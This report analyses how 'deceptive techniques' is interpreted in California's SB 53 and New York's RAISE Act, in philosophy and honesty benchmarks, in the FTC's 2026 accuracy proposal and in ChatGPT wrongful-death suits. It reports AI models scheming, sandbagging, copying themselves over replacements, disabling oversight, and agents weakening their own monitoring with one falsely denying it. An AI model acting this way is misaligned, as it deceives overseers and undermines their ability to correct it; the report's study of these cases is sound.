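California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer, which a company may have to report before anyone is hurt. But the act does not define deception. Most of the definitions that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed depend on what the model believes or intends, and researchers have no agreed way to determine either one.

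### The clause

The fourth kind of incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) must meet several conditions. The model must be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It must use deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", so deceiving only customers or the public does not count. The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, so a model that gave its developer a false account of some unrelated task would not qualify.

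The behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. Researchers often set up scenarios meant to make a model deceive them, and presumably the legislature did not want a report each time this worked. Finally, the model must act in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that deceives its monitors is arguably evading control already, so the scale of the possible harm is harder to show. The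 act gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

The legislature defined twelve terms for this part of the act but did not define "deceptive techniques", "controls" or "monitoring". Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's web page for these reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, mentions critical safety incidents but does not explain what counts as deceptive. The developer therefore has to decide that first. It has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and it must explain why the incident qualifies. Large developers that break the act's rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

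In a dispute, a judge would probably start from the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the act, and might also look at California's Civil Code, which has defined deceit since 1872. Under the code, people commit deceit if they state as fact something untrue that they do not believe or have no reasonable grounds for believing, or if they hide a fact they have a duty to disclose. That covers some careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones. SB 53's own wording is ambiguous about intent, since "techniques" describes conduct but "to subvert" suggests a purpose.

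Some summaries already change the clause's meaning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this kind of incident as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards", which leaves out deception and adds that the evasion is deliberate. A model that openly ignored a restriction would fit this summary but not the statute.

The clause had its first public test after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Two weeks earlier, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had found each of the clause's conditions uncertain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skill,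 which is different from deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy, because the incident had injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the clause makes a company establish deception and increased risk before it has to report. A company often can't tell whether either has occurred until someone investigates, and reporting is meant to start that investigation. They would let deception trigger a report without making it necessary, and would also require reports of unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that same month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

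### From the laboratory to the statute

The clause closely resembles what safety researchers call scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users do not share. The exception for evaluations makes sense only to someone who knows that researchers run experiments to test for scheming. An analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cites several of those experiments as background. It also quotes the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed to advise on AI policy, which warned that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including evading oversight. The analysis is good evidence that legislators had access to the research. It does not establish who wrote the words "deceptive techniques" or what the drafter meant by them.

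The same analysis explains how deception became so important to the reporting duty. Legislators responded to opponents' objections by narrowing some other kinds of critical safety incident to cases that result in harm. They did not add that requirement to deception, so whether the state learns of a dangerous model before it causes harm can now depend on how a contested psychological term is interpreted.

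The committee described one of the experiments differently from the paper it cited. It wrote that a model due for replacement had copied itself over the new version, "suggesting a goal of self-preservation". The paper, *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, tests models for deception. The researchers had assigned the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, so it may have copied itself only because it could not otherwise complete the assignment.

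The committee also cited a 2023 episode in which GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it had poor eyesight and needed help with a test meant to keep out bots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out that the evaluators had directed the model to TaskRabbit and used the site on its behalf. The model came up with the false statement itself, but the episode is weaker evidence of a model escaping oversight than the committee's summary implies.

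### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming has a wider problem with this sort of evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978, many researchers believed that apes were on the verge of real language.

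The psychologist Herbert Terrace was one of them until he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign plea for an orange, with no grammar. A more mundane explanation, that Nim signed more or less at random until food arrived, fitted the data just as well. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published the results.

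Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, which relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of human minds without sufficient reason. They break the claim that a model schemes into parts: it has goals its developers don't want, pursues them without instruction, knows that they are unwanted and hides them, and may try to influence its own training. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the rest. If a model disables oversight after researchers tell it to reach its goal "at all costs", the experiment shows that it can do so, but not that it would without such a prompt.

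They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they worry that weak findings could influence policy.

Researchers who study scheming have answers to some of these criticisms. Meinke and colleagues did use comparisons. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% on multiplication problems when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had read that a high score would count against it. They also repeated some tests without telling the model to pursue its goal at all costs, and some models still schemed, though less often.

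*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025, measures a narrower behaviour called covert action, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Training reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often realised they were being tested and behaved better as a result, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside tests. These studies address much of the complaint about controls, but they do less to address the complaint about psychological vocabulary, which California's legislators borrowed.

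The statute makes the problem worse by excluding evaluations designed to elicit deception, where researchers can vary the model's incentives and see what changes. A company that finds a false statement in its ordinary logs has a single event with no control condition, and 15 days to decide whether it counts as deception.

### What deception requires

James Mahon, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception in this sense has to succeed, so the student who lied to the dean deceived nobody. People can also deceive without lying, for instance by packing a suitcase in front of a neighbour to make the neighbour think they are about to travel.

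Francis Ward, who also led the work on testing intent through behaviour, formalised a similar definition with colleagues in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They use causal games, which are causal models where some variables are players' decisions and each player has a utility. In their example, a signaller knows whether it is strong or weak and can defend its position or retreat. A second player, the target, sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak.

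The signaller gets 2 points if the target leaves it alone. It gets another point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Suppose signallers are strong nine times in ten and always defend, and the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. Now consider a weak signaller that defends.

The first step is to establish what the target believes. Ward and colleagues treat belief as acceptance. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. The target holds back, as it would if it could see that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it could see that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

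The signaller must not believe the claim, but it does not have to believe that the claim is false. The definition is therefore looser than Mahon's and can cover a bluffer who neither knows nor cares what is true. Here the signaller knows that it is weak.

The signaller must also have caused the target's choice intentionally, by a test much like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. The weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, whereas retreating would lead the target to attack and leave the signaller with only 1. If the target were certain not to attack whatever the signaller did, the signaller could retreat and get 3 points. It therefore defended in order to keep the target from attacking. All the conditions hold, so the weak signaller has deceived the target.

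This definition is useful because researchers can apply it to a program without settling whether the program has a mind. But acting as if something is true doesn't always mean believing it. A doctor may treat a patient for a dangerous infection as a precaution while waiting for lab results, without believing that the patient has it. The definition also can't be used to determine what a player believes about claims that don't affect the player's actions.

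*AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception in more purely behavioural terms, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system does not need beliefs or goals of its own, as long as it regularly behaves in ways that tend to produce false beliefs in others. The paper's best-known example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend it against anyone who did so.

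In the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann objects that behavioural definitions cannot consistently distinguish deception from error. Thormann mainly criticises definitions by Leonard Dung and Christian Tarsney, but the objection also applies to Park and colleagues' definition. For example, a chatbot rewarded in training for pleasing its users might come to represent every user's ideas as brilliant. It systematically tells users so, and they believe it and approve. This looks like deception on a behavioural definition, but on Mahon's it is a mistake, because the chatbot is reporting what it represents as true.

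Thormann also points out that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system, so a definition of deception ought to specify what researchers should look for inside a model. This seems right for research, but a reporting law may not need the same precision, because the state would want to know about a model that systematically misinforms its developer about its own monitoring, even if the model was sincere.

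### Whether language models have beliefs

Mahon's definition applies to a language model only if the model can believe something. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, even in people. Some hold that it is an internal state that represents the world and has a particular function, such as tracking what is true. Others hold that believing something means behaving in ways best explained by attributing that belief. Thormann describes how some supporters of each view extend it to language models.

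Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue from models' behaviour that beliefs and desires explain what models do better than numerical weights and predicted words do, as do Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Critics reply that models are too unstable for this explanation because they fail in ways that are hard to reconcile with a settled view of the world. Emily Bender and colleagues offered another explanation, describing language models as stochastic parrots that repeat patterns of words from their training data. Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an actor, in which case any beliefs may belong to the character and not to the model.

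Other researchers examine the model's internal activity. They record this activity while the model processes true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from it which statements are true. Accurate probes suggest that the model represents truth somewhere. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some probes failed even on simple negations of the sentences they were trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for treating a model's internal states as beliefs. The states should be mostly accurate where the model is competent, be consistent with one another, take a similar form across subjects, and affect what the model writes. The last requirement is especially important for deception, because a probe might pick up information that the model never uses.

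Thormann tries to avoid the dispute by lowering the standard. A "g-belief" is any state that works together with a "g-desire" to produce behaviour suited to satisfying the g-desire if the g-belief is true. The two must also be able to vary separately, and these variations must change the behaviour. A thermostat has both, since its reading and its target temperature can each change and together they control the heating, while a table has neither because it cannot change what it does. By this standard, language models could quite easily have g-beliefs. Finding out which g-belief led to a particular false statement is harder, and still requires evidence from inside the model or from careful experiments.

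### Honesty and accuracy

A cruder approach is to ask the model the same thing when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, does this with more than 1,500 examples. In each, one prompt pressures the model to say something false, and other prompts ask about the same facts neutrally. In one example, the model acts as a public-relations assistant for the rapper Ja Rule and has to answer whether the Fyre Festival, a notorious failed event, had cheated its customers. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, MASK counts it as a lie. MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

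A model that consistently states a false belief is honest but inaccurate, while one that knows the facts and denies them is accurate but dishonest. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of honest answers, at about 47%, and many of its other answers were evasive. Larger models were generally more accurate but not more honest. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the difference between accuracy and honesty is still important.

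Ren and colleagues argue that earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy instead. The most popular was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. A model that fails it through ignorance can pass by learning more facts. The BBQ bias benchmark has a similar weakness.

Some researchers had been open about the substitution. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI explained that measuring honesty would require knowing the model's beliefs, which OpenAI could not infer, so it would measure truthfulness instead. Readers who saw the same kind of score under the heading "honesty", without that explanation, could reasonably have taken it as evidence that a model would not lie.

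MASK also measures something different from what its name suggests. It often pressures the model to lie through instructions that give it a role and an interest to protect, so a lie may show obedience to a dishonest operator more than the model's own dishonesty. The person asking the question may be misled either way. But the difference is decisive under SB 53, because a model that lies to the public on its operator's instructions has not used deceptive techniques against its developer.

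### An agent's false denial

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work. One of them then "falsely claimed" to its user that it had not done so, in the company's words as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no "satisfying explanation". The company had not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

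TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* was less cautious, and its headline added that the agents "then lied about it". OpenAI's phrase could describe a mistake, and language models sometimes give wrong accounts of their own earlier work. Calling the denial a lie implies that the agent did not believe what it wrote. The headline also attributed the denial to several agents, when only one had made it.

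The table applies each definition to that denial.

| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahon | Did the agent know the claim was false and intend the user to believe it, and did the user believe it? | Unknown |
| Ward and colleagues | Did the user act as if the monitor were in place, and did the agent make the claim for that reason? | Unknown, but open to experiment |
| Park and colleagues | Does the agent regularly create false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth? | Not shown by one denial |
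| Thormann | Did states that work like beliefs and desires produce a strategic falsehood? | Unknown without studying the model |
| MASK | Does the agent give a different answer when asked neutrally? | Unknown, but easy to test |
| California's Civil Code | Did the speaker disbelieve the claim, or have no reasonable grounds for it? | Probably yes, if the code applied to software |

Most of the unknowns concern why the agent denied removing the monitor. OpenAI could rerun the agent from just before the denial, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and vary the consequences of its answer. If the agent denied the removal only when admitting it would lead the user to restore the monitor, that would be strong evidence of deception. If it gave the same wrong answer whatever the consequences, error would be more likely.

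Even a clear finding of deception would probably not make the incident reportable, because the clause requires deception that serves to subvert monitoring, and this agent had removed its monitor before it made the false claim. The state would have to argue that the denial helped to keep the monitor off. It would have less trouble with two other points. The user was a programmer on an internal OpenAI project, so a court could well treat the denial as directed against the developer, and the exception for evaluations does not apply because the agents were doing ordinary work.

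The condition on catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI did not consider these incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and nothing public connects them to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A model that hides the loss of its own monitoring arguably makes every other danger harder to catch. That is a reasonable safety argument, but if it were enough to meet the condition, almost any successful deception about monitoring would count as a catastrophic risk, and the condition would exclude few such cases.

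The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the incidents, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Cal OES must publish a yearly summary starting in January 2027, but the summary must not identify the companies.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a different test in 2025. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, whether or not the model was being deceptive. It also covered a critical failure of a developer's controls. In both cases, the event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

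New York dropped that wording after Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its text from SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on deceptive techniques word for word, again without defining it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

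New York's deadline differs. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot wait until it is sure of the facts. The deadline does not settle what "deceptive" means, however. A company that reads the word as requiring proven intent could know the same facts as a company that reports, yet have no reason to believe that it must report.

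From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not extend to the clause on deception. The act's whistleblower chapter, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, repeats that clause for any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold, so the legislature would have to make any later correction in two places.

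### How strong the evidence is

The difference between the definitions of deception is so far only a risk for the statute. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not require a report, but Snow, as quoted, did not say which condition the intrusion failed to meet. If it failed the condition on catastrophic risk, no report would have been required under any definition of deception.

The committee's analysis comes closer to a translation failure. It cited an experiment on assigned goals as a sign of self-preservation, and legislators had that analysis when they considered the bill. There is no evidence that a more accurate description of the experiment would have changed the clause or anyone's vote.

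The honesty benchmarks partly demonstrate a translation failure. Researchers used accuracy scores as evidence of honesty, but MASK found that models with good scores on truthfulness tests would often lie under pressure. The evidence does not show that a developer, customer or regulator relied on such a score to make a decision that a real test of honesty would have changed.

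## Deception of customers: the US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law nationally, judges deception by how customers are likely to understand what a company tells them. This legal definition avoids hard questions about what a model believes or intends. In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying it to the way companies train AI models. The proposal relies heavily on the word "accuracy" but does not define it.

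### The Commission's test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people do or decide about the product. If the seller is targeting a particular group, the Commission judges from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A claim can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

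Workado, for example, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing on general text found it to be 53% accurate. An ordinary buyer would have believed the claim, and accuracy is the main reason to buy such a tool. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone at Workado knew the claim was wrong.

Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that a company's motive is irrelevant. The Commission also doesn't have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone, according to Free Press (2026), a media campaign group. Fraud is much harder to prove, because a victim generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading and meant the victim to rely on it,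 and that the victim relied on it and suffered a loss.

A misleading claim about a chatbot can violate Section 5 even if the chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, just as a misleading label on a bottle of vitamins can.

### The proposed statement

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) approved a draft by two votes to none and asked for comments.

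In its draft, the Commission first argues that AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems give the best output reasonably possible, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Customers have learned to trust these systems, and one developer found that customers accept more than 90% of answers without checking them. The Commission concludes that customers reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. It says companies that steer outputs towards other objectives are therefore "likely to deceive", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

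Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid this by making clear that it prioritises objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The notice would have to be prominent and persistent, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

Complying with a state law would not be a defence. The draft's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Commission says makes companies avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact (unjustified burdens on a protected group from a neutral practice). The Commission argues that federal law preempts, or overrides, such a law to the extent that the two conflict. It calls the act "recently revised", but Colorado had already repealed those rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration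 targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, though it can still indicate which cases the agency will bring.

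### A mistake, a refusal and an adjusted score

Suppose a chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for a tax return, though nobody designed it to do so. The new theory does not cover this mistake, because a footnote in the draft distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations (confident false statements) that result from the limits of the technology. The older rule might still apply. If the company had advertised that its tax answers were always right, the advertisement would be deceptive whatever caused the error.

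Free Press objects to this distinction between design choices and hallucinations, which is hard to draw in practice. Developers can make a model guess less often by rewarding answers such as "I don't know" during training. If a company chooses not to do this because customers like confident answers, some of the model's errors result from a design choice. It is unclear whether the Commission would count them as honest mistakes.

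Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous questions, and it won't tell a student how a nerve toxin works. Another footnote exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. But textbooks explain how nerve toxins work, and such an explanation is probably protected speech, so the exemption might not cover this refusal. Sayyed argues that the exemptions may be sensible policy but do not follow from the Commission's theory, since an undisclosed safety rule also keeps customers from getting what they asked for.

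Still, an open refusal is less misleading than a distorted answer, because the student can see that the model has not answered. The student might have taken a vague or incomplete explanation for the model's best effort. But a customer could object even to open refusals if the company had not mentioned them before selling a subscription.

The proposal most clearly applies to a model that a developer has secretly adjusted to change group outcomes. For example, an employer might buy a program to predict how well applicants will do a job, without knowing that the developer has raised women's scores so that men and women pass at similar rates. If the developer advertises the scores as its best predictions, it will probably mislead a reasonable employer on a material point. The developer would avoid this by telling the employer about the adjustment.

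But the adjustment does not necessarily make the scores less accurate. If the developer trained the program on ratings by managers who had underrated women, the higher scores might predict performance better. The health-care software that used cost to measure need had a similar flaw. Predicting illness instead would have changed which groups got extra help and made the software more accurate about who needed it. The draft concedes in a footnote, which Sayyed quotes, that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

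### Whether there is an accurate baseline

The Commission needs some idea of what a model's accurate output would have been before it can claim that a company steered the model away from accuracy. Sayyed accepts accuracy as a benchmark for factual questions, but not for marriage advice or a draft of a persuasive essay, where many answers could be good.

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, go further in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), objecting that no "unaltered" model exists to serve as a baseline. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen similarly argues that the Commission misunderstands how companies build AI systems. A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into a useful chatbot, developers have to choose examples of good answers and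 reward the model for giving similar ones, so every chatbot has been steered in some sense.

A more radical objection draws on Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models produce plausible text with no concern for truth, so their output is bullshit even when it happens to be correct. They call it at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead people about what one is doing. If they are right, one could argue that the Commission is trying to protect an accuracy that the models never had.

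This argument confuses caring about the truth with being accurate. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth, but it can be accurate, and a manufacturer can secretly set it to read two degrees low. Researchers can likewise check how often a chatbot gets tax deadlines right before and after a change in its training. Developers also train current models on problems with checkable answers, so it is less convincing to call the whole process indifferent to truth. The objection that there is no "unaltered" model is better, but it mainly affects questions without a checkable answer.

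Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) proposes a different baseline, the beliefs a reader would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from that baseline. Under semi-ideal conditions, the reader has been given all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it, but need not reason well.

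For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a diet works, and would settle on 60% after seeing the evidence. A chatbot's answer is deceptive if it tends to lower her estimate to 40% or raise it to 90%, because either leaves her further from 60% than she began. An answer that raises it to 65% is not deceptive. Neither the model's intentions nor the literal truth of its words affects whether an answer is deceptive.

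Tarsney does not use the objective truth as the baseline because doing so could justify paternalism. For instance, a chatbot might conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead an irrational reader to the correct belief that the vaccine is generally safe.

The definition covers the wrong tax deadline even though nobody designed the error. It would not usually cover the open refusal, unless the wording suggested that no answer existed. It might cover the hiring score, depending on whether the score brought the employer closer to what they would believe about the applicants on reflection.

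Tarsney and the Commission both look at the effect on an audience, but the Commission is concerned with customers' beliefs about a product, while Tarsney's definition can apply to any belief. The definition gives no single answer where informed people would still disagree, so the same reply about a contested historical question might deceive one reader and not another. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model properly would take thousands of hours of human work.

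### The case for the statement

Customers can't inspect how a company has trained its model, and often can't judge its answers either. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. The Commission's principle is most persuasive for commercial aims. Tarsney gives the example of a navigation app that takes drivers past particular billboards or restaurants. Drivers who trusted it to find the best route would have good reason to feel deceived, even if it never gave them false information.

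In at least one well-known case, a company's other aims also made a model less accurate. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where this made no sense. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours market solutions, cites Gemini as evidence that competition corrects such problems, since public criticism made Google change the product quickly. But those images were obviously wrong, whereas an employer looking at a list of scores could not easily detect a hidden adjustment.

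### Objections in the public comments

ICLE mainly objects that the Commission has not identified a representation that would mislead a reasonable customer. OpenAI says on its website that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on outputs without checking them, and Google, xAI and DeepSeek give similar warnings. ICLE doubts that vague slogans, such as the description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", outweigh these warnings. Courts generally treat such language as puffery, meaning boasts that reasonable customers don't take literally.

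However, warning customers that a model may make mistakes does not tell them that its developer has deliberately slanted its answers. ICLE's stronger argument is that none of the policies it reviewed promises complete ideological neutrality.

Sayyed asks for evidence of what customers expect, such as surveys or tests of how people interpret particular advertisements. The 90% figure indicates that people rely on chatbots, but they might assume that developers balance accuracy against safety and the law. Sayyed also notes that the main evidence for secret ideological training is a single news article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. All but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, according to BCLP.

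Several commenters object to the draft's politics. Its examples of steering concern "equity", disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", and Sayyed argues that a principle about undisclosed objectives should apply to any objective. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the draft. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the Commission that state laws raise free-speech problems but urged it to use its own powers with restraint. ICLE argues that training a chatbot involves editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a social media company's choices about what to show. The Supreme Court has not decided this question.

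The argument for preemption is the weakest part of the draft. Courts may find a conflict when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. ICLE contrasts the draft with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which federal rules stopped makers of generic drugs from changing their labels as state law required. ICLE knows of no state AI law that puts companies in that position. As Sayyed argues, a company could adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell customers it had done so. The Commission accepts that adequate disclosure can prevent deception, which undermines its claim that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law.

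### Deceptive companies and deceptive models

The Commission and safety researchers are both concerned with hidden objectives, but they mean different things by deception. In a Section 5 case, the company deceives its customers and the model is the product, whereas in research on scheming, the model is the deceiver and its developer may be the victim. If a developer trains a chatbot to secretly favour advertisers, the chatbot is not scheming against the developer, but the company may well be deceiving its customers. A model could also hide its actions from its developer without making any of the company's claims to customers misleading.

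A business that confuses the two might read a low score on a scheming test as assurance that a chatbot will treat its customers honestly, or a journalist might report an FTC finding of deception as evidence that a model had plotted against people. Neither mistake appears to have been documented. ICLE and Sayyed both treat the draft as a proposal about companies' claims and design choices, not models' intentions.

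The word "accuracy" is more likely to cause trouble. Machine-learning engineers use it to mean the share of a model's outputs that match a chosen set of correct answers. If the Commission treated a fall in that figure as proof that a company had steered its hiring software away from the truth, it could punish the company for correcting biased data. The Commission does not appear to have brought a case on this theory, so the two meanings of deception and the undefined use of "accuracy" are so far only risks.

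## Harm: flagged messages, injured people and the ChatGPT lawsuits

The FTC can act on a misleading claim without showing that it injured anyone, but people who sue for compensation have to prove that they were harmed and that the defendant is responsible. AI developers mostly use "harm" for a kind of text. Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, score messages for self-harm, violence or hatred. Safety benchmarks count how often a model writes prohibited text. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, families are using records of flagged text as evidence that OpenAI is responsible for deaths.

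### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about his distress. It also alleges that the chatbot drew him away from his family and gave him dangerous information. No jury has yet heard these claims.

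OpenAI's moderation software gives each message a score for self-harm content. The complaint says the software flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It flagged two or three a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. It gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of 0%. OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

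The complaint describes this software as "designed to identify users at risk". But a score of 90% measures the classifier's confidence that a message belongs in a category, not the writer's chance of coming to harm. A novelist or a worried friend might write the same words. The rising number of flags is better evidence of danger than any single score. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and found signs such as growing isolation, but the complaint does not say that the company ran such an analysis at the time.

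Word counts are weaker evidence. The complaint says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that total would include any message urging him to call a crisis line.

Text can also contribute to an injury without containing anything that would trigger a filter. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over his son's conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. There would be no reason for a classifier to flag either word, but Habib believes ChatGPT convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

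### OpenAI's answer and the state of the litigation

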